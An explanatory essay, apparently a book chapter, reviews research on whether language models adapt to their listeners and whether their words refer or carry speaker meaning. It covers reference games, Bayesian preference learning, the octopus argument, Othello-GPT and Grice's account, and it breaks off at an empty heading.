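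This is what one would expect if GPT-5 had described the figures the same way to anyone. But its turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with 7 for people. Two descriptions of that length are bound to share some wording, so the measure could easily have missed a small effect of the partner. When the researchers tracked the reuse of wording over time, they found slightly more between real GPT-5 partners in the middle rounds. GPT-5 also had less opportunity to settle on names, since each figure came up an average of 1.7 times in its games, compared with 3.9 in the human ones.

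### Checking and repairing

A user asks a chatbot, "Will I need it on Saturday?" without saying what "it" is or where she is going. A friend would ask what she meant, but a chatbot may assume she means an umbrella and answer.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared how often people and language models try to establish common ground, for example by asking what someone means or confirming that they have understood. The models did this less than people, and tended to write as if the common ground already existed. Training on people's preferences made them do it even less, probably because someone comparing two replies will often prefer one that gives an answer over one that asks a question. A 2025 study by Shaikh and others found the same shortage in records of real conversations with chatbots, and found that early failures to establish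 common ground predicted trouble later. In the persuasion game described earlier, people also did better than o1-preview largely because they thought to ask questions.

A newer model, GPT-5.2, has shown the opposite fault of confirming too much. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, paired people and GPT-5.2 in every combination for a game in which a director described twelve baskets to a matcher over four rounds. They advised GPT-5.2 in its prompt to confirm things when necessary, but it did so routinely. As matcher, it often repeated the director's whole description back, where people just typed "got it". In some games, every turn ended with a request for confirmation.

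These checks are poor evidence that GPT-5.2 was monitoring its partner's understanding, because it made them whether or not there was any doubt. As the matcher, GPT-5.2 sometimes asked a question, got a suitable answer and still placed the wrong basket. When it was the director, some people who asked it to clarify its descriptions eventually gave up.

When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to people, the people placed about 85% correctly in the first round, and accuracy then fell by an average of about 15 percentage points per round. The model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order and kept introducing new words for baskets that its partner had already identified. When pairs of GPT-5.2 copies did the task, accuracy fell from 92% to 77%. Some of the decline may be due to the study's design, which used the model's lowest reasoning setting and didn't show it the pictures from earlier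 rounds again. In the later basket study, which kept those pictures available, pairs of GPT-5.2 copies remained accurate.

Jones and colleagues looked at whether speakers kept descriptions that had worked and changed those that had failed, as a sensible speaker would. People did this whether their partner was a person or GPT-5, and GPT-5 did it with another copy of itself. But when GPT-5 described figures to a person, its wording changed about as much after a success as after a failure. It did change its wording more after failures when the prompt told it to write more like a person. In a study that Zeng and colleagues summarise, GPT-4.1 sometimes gave no clarification when its human partner asked for one, or kept an assumption after being corrected.

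People often reword a request that a model has misunderstood, and the model then has to recognise it as the same request. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, tested this by translating requests through several languages and back into English, which changed the wording but was meant to preserve the purpose. They measured how much of the variation in a model's answers came from differences in purpose and how much from wording. Of the five Llama and Gemma models they tested, the larger ones usually responded more to purpose, but the improvement was often modest.

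### Learning from a listener's choices

A listener's replies also show what he wants. Qiu, Sha and colleagues tested whether Gemma 2 models could learn a user's preferences from a series of choices, and found that the models' performance stayed the same as they received more information (*Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?*, 2024). The researchers extended the work in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025).

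In each of the five rounds of their task, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, who then reveals which one she prefers. She never explains her preferences, so the model has to infer them from her choices. Suppose she picks a direct flight of under four and a half hours for $750 over a ten-hour one with two stops for $100. She must care about something besides a low price, which could be speed or the number of stops. If she later prefers a slow direct flight to a faster one with a stop, she probably cares about the number of stops.

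The researchers compared the models with people and with a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly, updating the probability of every possible set of preferences after each choice. They tested all three on new sets of flights, where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Who recommends the flight | Correct after one choice | Correct after five choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion weights) | 37% | 37% |
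| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion weights) | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 trained on the Bayesian program's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

The smaller Gemma 2 did not improve after four more choices. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, say that models without special training often make simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. People did not do very well either, and two of the larger models beat them. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what today's best models can do.

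Gemma 2 learned more from the Bayesian program's guesses, many of which were wrong, than from correct answers. The guesses were examples of how to act while still unsure what the user wanted, and they improved as the evidence came in. The correct answers gave no such example because they came from an assistant that already knew what the user wanted. What Gemma learned also carried over to recommending hotels and shopping for real products online.

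*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined what this training changed inside Gemma. The version trained on the guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. When it disagreed, it tended to recommend the program's second choice. Probes could recover an estimate of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both versions, more accurately from the version trained on the guesses.

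When the researchers edited these estimates, the version trained on guesses partly changed its recommendations to match. Moving its estimates into the other version improved that version's recommendations, but they were still not as good. So the training had given Gemma a representation of what the user wanted, which Gemma at least partly used. This is good evidence that a language model can learn about a particular listener from her replies, although here Gemma was choosing a flight for her rather than the words to describe it.

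### This listener or any reader

When a chatbot's reply is easy to understand, the model may have fitted its words to its representation of the listener, or it may have a habit of writing clearly for an average reader. Post-training could easily produce this habit, because it adjusts the model to please a great many people. The habit isn't parroting, since someone who writes a leaflet about flu jabs has it too and expects to be understood without knowing who will read it. But it involves less than fitting one's words to a particular listener.

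Some of the best evidence that ordinary models go beyond this habit comes from teaching tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked models to help a learner find a route through a network of points, each worth some reward. The learner knows only some of the links between the points. The teacher sees all the links and the route the learner took, and may reveal one link. A teacher who ignored the learner could reveal the link between the most valuable points. A better teacher would notice, for example, that the learner had passed by a valuable point, and conclude that the learner didn't know the link to it.

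Most of the models taught well, and a formula for the better teacher predicted most models' choices more accurately than the simpler rules the researchers tried. People were more divided, with some reasoning about the learner and others relying on simple rules. As with the Rational Speech Act model, a good fit doesn't show how the models made their choices. But the formula's advantage over the simpler rules makes it likely that most of these models took account of what the learner didn't know.

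In the same study, Harootonian and colleagues asked the models, before some of the lessons, to mark three links that the learner probably didn't know. The models tended to pick sensible ones, but the exercise didn't reliably improve their later teaching, and it made some of them worse. People had taught better after the same exercise. The models may already have been making this inference, in which case writing it down would add little. Even so, a model that correctly states what its listener doesn't know won't necessarily use that information well.

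The teaching and flight experiments concern what a model tells or recommends to its listener. The evidence that models also fit their wording to the listener is weaker. GPT-5 described figures at much the same length no matter how often its partner had understood, and when that partner was a person, it didn't reliably change a description that had failed. GPT-5.5 used short names only when given blunt instructions to do so. Without such instructions, these models' wording looks more like clear writing for an average reader than wording chosen for a particular listener.

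People also rely on habit, but they depart from it when a partner looks puzzled and save effort when the partner has understood. The models in these studies did both much less reliably. Habit would also explain why GPT-5.2 asked for confirmation when there was nothing to confirm, since it is usually polite to ask whether something is clear.

The experiment with the newcomer could help decide between the two explanations. Researchers could let an open model play until it used short names, then tell it that somebody new had taken over as matcher. A model that had only learned to make later mentions shorter would keep writing "leaping dancer". A model that was fitting its words to the listener would describe the figure in full again, and return to the short name when its old partner came back. Researchers could also edit the model's internal representation of what its partner knows, leaving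 the text of the game unchanged. If this alone made the descriptions longer, the model would be choosing its words based on its representation of what this listener knows.

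## Whether a model's words are about anything in the world

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it stands for. When a mother at the door says "It's raining", her word "raining" refers to the rain in the street. A chatbot that prints the same sentence has never been out in the rain. Its sentence may suit the user perfectly, but its only connection with the weather may be the one the user makes when reading it.

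### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known argument that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. They start from the purposes for which people speak, such as getting someone to open a window, and call these communicative intents. They define meaning as a set of pairs, each joining an expression to an intent that it can evoke:

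$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of intents. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. The intents concern something outside language, such as a window, a bank account or a world the speaker has imagined. The standing meaning of the words helps a listener but is often not enough. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to know the pose with one hand inside the coat.

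Bender and Koller then tell a story that closely resembles the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Two castaways, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

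The octopus passes for B in small talk. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in reply to similar messages. A may accept this because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to tell her. When Bender and Koller gave A's plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

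The story has proved a poor forecast of what language models would be unable to write. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that models were already giving plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. But they don't think this solves the problem. In their version of the story, the castaways never notice the switch, and the octopus's messages still seem to have no meaning of their own.

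Bender and Koller also denied that more text would help. They argued that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Their argument assumes that a system without meanings can only memorise, but language models can write suitable replies to messages they have never encountered.

Their other evidence comes from children. Dutch children who watch German television don't learn German from it, and toddlers don't pick up the name of an object from someone speaking behind a screen. Pepperberg's parrots Alo and Kyaaro likewise learned words from live trainers but not from tapes. These studies show how children and parrots learn, but a language model reads far more text than any child hears and learns in a different way, so it may not need the same help.

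The argument comes down to three steps:

1. The meaning of a word depends on a relation between the word and something outside language.
2. Text contains only the words, so a model trained on text alone can't learn that relation.
3. If a model hasn't learned the relation, its words have no meaning except what readers supply.

Philosophers who think that meaning lies in the relations between concepts deny step 1. Those who look for representations of the world inside the network deny step 2, and those who think that a model's words inherit their reference from people deny step 3. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

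### Names that people pass on

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) describe ants at a picnic whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A student called Luke texts the same words. Luke had never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he read that sentence, which is wrong because the proof was Kurt Gödel's.

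The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano. Yet Luke has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel, and the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead.

The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained such cases in the 1970s. People start using a name for somebody, others pick it up from them, and the name reaches Luke. His word refers to Peano, whatever Luke believes, because the chain of use leads back to Peano. Putnam added that speakers rely on experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if he points at an elm and calls it a beech.

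Putnam also imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both would have believed the same things about what they called "water". But they would have been referring to different liquids, because the history of the word on each planet involved a different liquid.

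Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. A model that has read about Peano knows as little about him as Luke does, but the word "Peano" in its training text has a history that leads back to the man. If the model belongs to the community that uses the name, its own "Peano" refers to him too. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that it belongs, but they think the main evidence that it does is that chatbots converse in ordinary ways. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts that Kripke also required anyone who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the people they got it from, and a model may be unable to have that intention.

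To make isolation from the world seem less important, Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that Izzy can refer to Peano. But they may say so because Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, in which case the example doesn't support the claim that a language model can refer. It still shows that lack of sensory contact isn't enough by itself to rule out reference.

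Millière and Buckner report that the philosopher Jessica Pepp thinks mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on a word's reference. If she is right, a parrot that learned "It's raining" from the mother at the door may also be using a word that refers to rain. Someone who calls language models parrots could therefore accept the whole argument from inherited reference. It gives a good reason to think that a model's words are about something, but no reason to think the model does more than a parrot.

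The argument also covers only part of the umbrella sentence. The history of the word "raining" connects it with rain in general, but the weather report the program has just fetched connects the chatbot's "It's raining" with this afternoon's rain near this user.

### When a model names something new

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine what they call bibliotechnism, the view that a language model passes on what people have written, as a library does, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, any meaning in the model's text must be derivative. The word "Shakespeare" in a copy of a biography refers to the poet because the author's word did. If a page blew into a photocopier, the accidental copies would refer to him too. Philosophers use "derived intentionality" for aboutness that comes from people in this way,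 and "original intentionality" for aboutness that a system has by itself.

Unlike a photocopier, which repeats whole sentences, a language model writes new ones. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that each word in a new sentence inherits its meaning from the training text. They also suggest that the sentence as a whole has a meaning because what the model writes depends on whether its training text made sense, so a model trained on gibberish would write gibberish.

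A program that drew single words at random from a library might print "Shakespeare was born in 1564." Lederman and Mahowald think "Shakespeare" would still refer to the poet, but the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, like letters the wind had formed in sand. They think a sentence such as "the dog chased the bird" probably also means nothing when it comes from a program that only tracks which word follows which, but does mean something when it comes from a chatbot.

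Bibliotechnism has more trouble with names that a model invents. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for the person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference if nobody had called him that before.

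In a stronger example, a model draws a new picture with typed characters, names its parts and then uses those names to describe it. Nobody can have referred to those parts before, because they didn't exist until the model drew them.

A defender of the library view could look for some person whose intentions give the new names their reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who gave feedback in post-training. Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such feedback could also complete the task.
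- The model's makers. A thermometer can display a temperature nobody has ever thought of, because its maker intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But one team might build a model as a chatbot while another built the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model could name things.
- The user who asked for the names. The request might have come from a program that generates prompts at random, and the new name would seem to refer just as well.
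- The reader. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising answer, but it lets in too much. Suppose a species of frog croaked only on nights before rain, and the croak sounded like "rain". A listener could learn about the weather from it, but the frog wouldn't be using an English word.

The problem disappears if the model can intend a name to refer to something. Lederman and Mahowald explore interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. The explanation must give accurate predictions in a wide range of situations, and they must be easy to work out. If a model reads that Lu is a professor of French history, we can suppose that it believes this and predict that it will say Lu teaches students and reads French. Trying to predict the same reply from the model's billions of weights would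 be hopeless. An interpretationist can therefore say that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre.

Lederman and Mahowald think the invented names are some evidence that models have such intentions, though they also have some sympathy with the view that these names don't refer to anything. The Robespierre example is weaker evidence than the drawing, because the description around the name would identify him without it. If a model calls part of its drawing "the old tower", keeps using that name for the same part, and can answer new questions about what stands next to it, then the model is using the phrase as a name.

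GPT-5 did something similar in the matching games, where a partner could often find the right figure from the phrase "leaping dancer". This suggests the model keeps track of the thing it has named. Researchers can test whether it does so without deciding whether it has intentions.

### Meaning from other words

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that Bender and Koller simply assume that meaning depends on reference. People understand "justice" and "wit", which have no obvious referents, and "perpetual motion machine", which can't have one. They can also work out that a king of San Francisco would live in the Presidio, even though the city has no king.

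Reference doesn't seem to fix the meaning of ordinary words either. A country could make its postage stamps from clear glass, or make them too small to see or larger than a house. Anyone who knows the word "stamp" could recognise these as stamps without having thought of them before, because people would still pay for them and attach them to letters to have the letters delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the meaning of "stamp" lies mainly in how the concept relates to others, such as payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers call these relations the concept's conceptual role.

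A model could learn many of these relations from text, because people with those concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this with working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity produced. Colour words are a good test, since a text-only model has never seen a colour. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that how such models arrange colour words internally partly matches how colours look to people. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 the numerical codes for some colours, and it did well at supplying codes for others. It had apparently learned how the colours are related, and needed only a few examples to connect those relations to the codes.

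On this view, the octopus has part of the meaning of "coconut" but doesn't know what coconuts look like, much as people once used the word "water" without knowing that water is H₂O. Piantadosi and Hill say that the word already had meaning before the discovery, and that people's concept of water became richer afterward.

One of several objections Millière and Buckner describe is that if all of a concept's relations contribute to its meaning, a change in any one belief could change the meaning of every word. Piantadosi and Hill themselves say that when credit cards became a new form of payment, the meaning of "postage stamp" changed along with that of "payment". Taken strictly, this would mean that no two people mean exactly the same thing by "stamp". One could reply that similar meanings are enough for conversation, but would then have to say how similar they need to be.

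A more serious objection is that a model may know everything English speakers say about rain, clouds, wet shoes and umbrellas, but the relations among those words still don't determine what has to be happening in the street for "It's raining" to be true. On the imaginary planet Twin Earth, the word "water" has the same relations to other words as on Earth, but it refers to a different liquid. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally consistent, so something outside the network has to explain why ours fits the world.

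The theory may also require more than relations between words. In Ned Block's version, a concept's role includes its connections to what a person perceives and does. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise notes that even theories that explain meaning through inference require some interaction with the world.

The theory works best for words that don't refer to anything. Many of its supporters say that the meaning of "and" consists in the inferences it allows, such as concluding "it's raining" from "it's raining and it's cold". *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) denies that even a model's "and" has any meaning. This is harder to accept than the same claim about "rain", because "and" doesn't refer to anything in the world that the model could have failed to connect it to.

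Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some words, and "rain" is surely one of them. Their argument makes it likely that a text-only model has much of the meaning of "justice" or "stamp". Their argument is weaker for the sentence about the rain, because the user wants to know about the weather outside.

### What makes an internal state a representation

Text is connected to the world through the people who write it. When it rains in Leeds, people there write about it, and what they write affects the weights of any model trained on it. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, argue that such an indirect connection is enough for knowledge, because people also build new knowledge on what others have found out. Most people know about the Andromeda galaxy only from what they have read or heard.

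But finding information in a network doesn't show that the network represents anything. Smoke carries information about fire, but nobody thinks it represents fire to itself. Millière and Buckner set out two conditions for representation that philosophers broadly agree on. The information condition, which probes test, is that an internal state must reliably carry information about the thing it represents. The use condition, which steering tests, is that this information must affect what the system does in a way that suits that thing.

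These two conditions don't explain how a representation can be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain makes the frog snap at flies, but bees sometimes trigger it too. If the state represented whatever triggered it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. To avoid this, many philosophers appeal to the state's function. Evolution kept the state because it helped frogs catch flies, so the state is in error when a bee triggers it. Training could similarly give functions to states in a neural network.

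Researchers can look for cases where a network misrepresents something. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe shows that the network recorded the subject as plural, and changing that record to singular also corrects the verb, the network probably misrepresented the subject. But this error is about grammar, and to show that models represent the world, researchers need to find states that stand for something outside the text.

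### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment on this question used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To tell which moves are legal, a player has to know whose disc is on each square, and a single move can change several squares.

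In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to continue the lists with legal moves. It could have done this by using patterns in which moves tend to follow which, as in the word-pair program, or by keeping a record of the board.

Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that very simple probes could read the contents of each square of the board from the network's activity. The probes worked best when they distinguished the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, rather than black from white, because the network represented the discs relative to whose turn it was.

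The researchers then altered the network's activity so that its record showed a disc as belonging to the other player, but left the list of moves unchanged. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. A move that was illegal on the real board could become a likely prediction if it was legal on the altered one. So the network was using its record of the board to predict moves, and the record met both the information condition and the use condition.

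Later studies, however, found that Othello-GPT works out the board using what researchers call a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate rules that each apply in limited circumstances and sometimes conflict. It doesn't seem to have one consistent procedure. One rule might be that the disc on a certain square has probably flipped if a disc has just been placed beside it and the square on its other side is occupied. The network adds up the results of many such rules, and the total is usually right.

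Whether this counts against the model having a representation of the board depends on how much one expects from such a representation. People often know their town as a patchwork of familiar routes and would draw an inaccurate map of it, but they still know where things are. But a patchwork is more likely to fail in unusual positions. Millière and Buckner also say there is no evidence that Othello-GPT tries out future moves on its internal board, as a person planning ahead would.

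A bigger limitation is that Othello is an unusually easy world to reconstruct. Anyone who knows the rules can work out the whole board from the list of moves, because nothing else affects it. No amount of text about Leeds determines the weather there, and some of that text is false. The experiment shows that a network trained to predict sequences can learn more than which items follow which, but not how much of the real world a chatbot can reconstruct from what people say about it.

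### Evidence from full language models

Garg's reanalysis of Llama 2 showed that the network had information about where real places are, but not that it used this information.

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used an intermediate fact that the question didn't mention, much as Othello-GPT used the contents of a square.

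Facts of this kind can affect a model's answers even when they shouldn't. Millière and Buckner cite 2025 work on syllogisms, which are short arguments whose validity depends only on their form. "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid although its conclusion is false. The researchers found a mechanism in language models that handled such arguments regardless of their subject, but what the models had learned about the world could override it. Overriding it this way is a mistake in logic, but it is also evidence that the stored information influences what the models write.

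In 2024 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. On negations of the same statements, the probes did worse than chance. The probes may have been detecting something that often goes with truth, such as sounding like a sentence from Wikipedia.

Millière and Buckner say it is controversial whether full language models use internal structures that match the real world, as Othello-GPT uses one that matches its board. The Dallas experiment is strong evidence that large models contain and use organised information about places. A sceptic can still say that the information concerns what people write about Texas and California, not the states themselves. Where most writers are right, information about what they write will usually agree with the facts, so deciding which of the two a model represents requires asking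 what its internal states are for.

### What training selects for

If nearly everyone wrongly wrote that Sydney was the capital of Australia, pretraining would reward a network for predicting "Sydney". So pretraining seems to give the network's internal states the function of tracking what people write, and of tracking the truth only where that helps with prediction.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training can make a model's internal states be about the world. People who rate a model's replies tend to prefer accurate ones. A rater who knows the capital of Australia will mark "Sydney" down and "Canberra" up, even if "Sydney" were the more likely continuation. Training on these ratings adjusts the weights to favour internal states that lead to accurate answers, and those states acquire the function of tracking the facts. If one of them later leads the model to say "Sydney", the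 model has made an error about Australia, not just about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that such a model understands anything.

Lederman and Mahowald's doubt about post-training applies here too, since models write text that seems meaningful after pretraining alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that such text may inherit its meaning from people, while post-training connects the model's own states to the world. But post-training would then matter less for what the words refer to.

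Ratings also may not select for truth. Raters reward what they believe and what they like to read, so the states that survive might have the function of tracking raters' opinions. The frog example raises the same problem. Tasks with checkable answers are better evidence for Coelho Mollo and Millière's view. When a program runs code that a model wrote, the result depends on whether the code works, not on whether anybody likes it. Their argument is therefore strongest for code and arithmetic, and weaker for subjects where nobody checks the replies against the facts.

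### Models that take images

Bender and Koller limited their 2020 argument to systems trained only to predict text. They imagined giving a model a huge body of English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then asking it how many dogs in a picture were jumping. They admitted that this test was unfair, and said that was the point, because the training had left out the connection between words and pictures. They accepted that a model could conceivably learn some meaning from training data that did supply such a connection.

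Developers now routinely train models on data that connects words with the world. A common method trains a network on pictures with captions, so that a picture of a dog and the words "a dog" produce similar internal activity. Bender and Koller themselves mentioned photographs as one way to make this connection.

The leading models now accept images, so the 2020 argument no longer applies to them as it stands. An octopus that had studied millions of captioned photographs could pick out a coconut. Anyone who still thinks the models' words lack meaning has to argue that pictures connect those words to the world too weakly. That is reasonable, because a photograph doesn't convey how heavy a coconut is or what happens when somebody throws one. But this newer argument is about how strong the connection is, whereas the original was that text-only models had no access to meaning at all.

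Coelho Mollo and Millière think images matter less than either side supposes. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives. A network trained to predict these recordings would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick. But like a text-only model, it would only have learned to predict data that other people had gathered. Connecting words with pictures links two kinds of data without explaining what makes either of them about the world.

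They conclude that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, and that a model needs internal states whose function is to track things in the world. But they accept that such recordings would carry far more information about the world than text does.

Images also let a chatbot's words depend on the user's surroundings. Suppose a user photographs the street from her window and asks whether she needs an umbrella. The chatbot replies "It's raining, take an umbrella", but would not have said this if the photograph had shown a dry street and a clear sky. Its use of "raining" depends on the rain outside her window, as the parrot Alex's use of "colour" depended on the objects in front of him. If Alex was labelling what he saw, so is the chatbot, although it sees the street only through her photograph.

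## Whether a model means something by what it says

Philosophers distinguish word meaning, which is what a sentence says in its language, from speaker meaning, which is what someone means by saying it on a particular occasion. The two can differ even when the speaker is a competent adult. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) imagine a doctor who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child and accidentally sends it to a nurse. The message tells the nurse to carry out a test, but the doctor did not mean that. A chatbot's sentence could likewise have a meaning even if the chatbot meant nothing by it.

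### Telling someone and letting them know

The standard account of speaker meaning comes from Grice's *Meaning* (1957). Grice first set aside the sense in which spots mean measles. In that sense, a patient's spots mean measles only if the patient has measles. Three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken and there is still room. The rings have this kind of meaning because a conductor uses them to tell people something.

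On Grice's account, a speaker who means something must intend to produce a belief in the listener, and must also intend the listener to recognise that intention. Grice added the second condition to exclude cases like that of a man who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect B. The man doesn't mean by this that B is the murderer. He isn't telling the detective anything, and his trick works only if the detective doesn't see what he is up to.

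That is still too broad. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to recognize that he wants her to believe it. But he has shown her that John is dead rather than told her, because the head would have convinced her whatever she thought his intentions were.

The missing condition is that the recognition must do some of the work. Grice compares a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X to a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he came across it by accident. The drawing will do so only if he thinks that whoever drew it was trying to tell him something and wasn't just doodling. On this account, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends:

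1. to produce an effect in a listener, such as a belief or an action;
2. the listener to recognise that she intends this;
3. this recognition to be part of the listener's reason for believing or acting.

The mother at the door meets all three conditions. She wants her son to believe that it's raining and to take the umbrella, and she wants him to see that she wants this. He hasn't looked outside, so he believes it's raining because he can see that she is telling him so. If she had opened the curtains instead, he would have seen the rain for himself, and her intentions would have made no difference.

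Grice thought that speakers seldom plan explicitly what they are going to mean, and he denied that his account filled conversation with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". We normally take people to intend what their words usually convey, and use the context when in doubt. For example, if a man calls for a pump at a fire, we assume he doesn't want a bicycle pump.

It would therefore be unfair to require a chatbot to have a conscious plan. But these rules of thumb only help us decide which intention a speaker has, once we have grounds for thinking that it has any. If we applied them to a parrot that says "It's raining", we would conclude that it intended to report the weather.

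### A parrot, a loudspeaker and a chatbot

A parrot that merely mimics fails even the condition about producing an effect, since it would say the same thing in an empty house. Alex is a harder case. He usually repeated a request if he got the wrong thing, so he was probably trying to get his trainer to do something. It is much less clear that he intended her to recognise this. He may only have learned that a certain sound brings a certain object, as people learn that a button brings the lift. His repeated requests don't settle this, because people also press the button again when the lift doesn't come.

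A station loudspeaker announces, "The next train is late." The loudspeaker intends nothing, but passengers are right to rely on the announcement, because engineers set up the system to report delays. Grice thought the meaning of a red traffic light similarly involves somebody's intentions, although it would be odd to say the city authorities meant something each time the light changed. The people responsible needn't know whom they are addressing. Stone and Stojnić mention a billboard that tells passing motorists "Jesus loves you", though whoever put it up has never met them.

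A chatbot's sentence is harder to trace to somebody's intention. Stone and Stojnić point out that engineers design the chatbot but don't directly design what its text says. No engineer decided, for example, that a particular user should read "take an umbrella". *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) suggested that the person operating a language model typically supplies the intent, because the model writes only when somebody prompts it.

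Sometimes the user is the one who means what a chatbot writes. If she asks it to draft a letter to her landlord, then reads, signs and sends the letter, she means what it says. But if she asks whether she needs an umbrella, she can't be the one who means the answer, because she doesn't know it yet.

### The argument that the output is meaningless

If nobody means anything by the chatbot's answer, its words may not mean anything either. The philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words need a speaker's intentions to have a meaning on a particular occasion, and that language models have no such intentions.

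Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about that, and on that interpretation she is right. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was nevertheless false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because Sita intended it to, even though the other interpretation was more natural.

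Pronouns raise the same problem, as in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers will assume that "she" is Maya, until they learn that Sita needs her own red glasses to see far. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, only the speaker's intention can settle who "she" refers to. If a language model printed these sentences without any such intention, there would be no fact about which woman "she" refers to.

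They then extend the argument to language in general, since any string of sounds could mean anything under some convention. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention decides which variety she is speaking. She can't choose freely, because she needs some reason to expect her listeners to understand her. These intentions don't have to be conscious. Sita has separate concepts for the two meanings of "bat", and she intends the animal meaning if her concept of the animal leads her to speak.

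People learn things from chatbots every day, which seems to conflict with the claim that the output is meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that readers supply the meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. If someone asks which mammals can fly and a chatbot prints "a bat", she takes this to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant. She may well learn something true, as she could from marks an ant accidentally left in the sand.

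### Words that nobody intended

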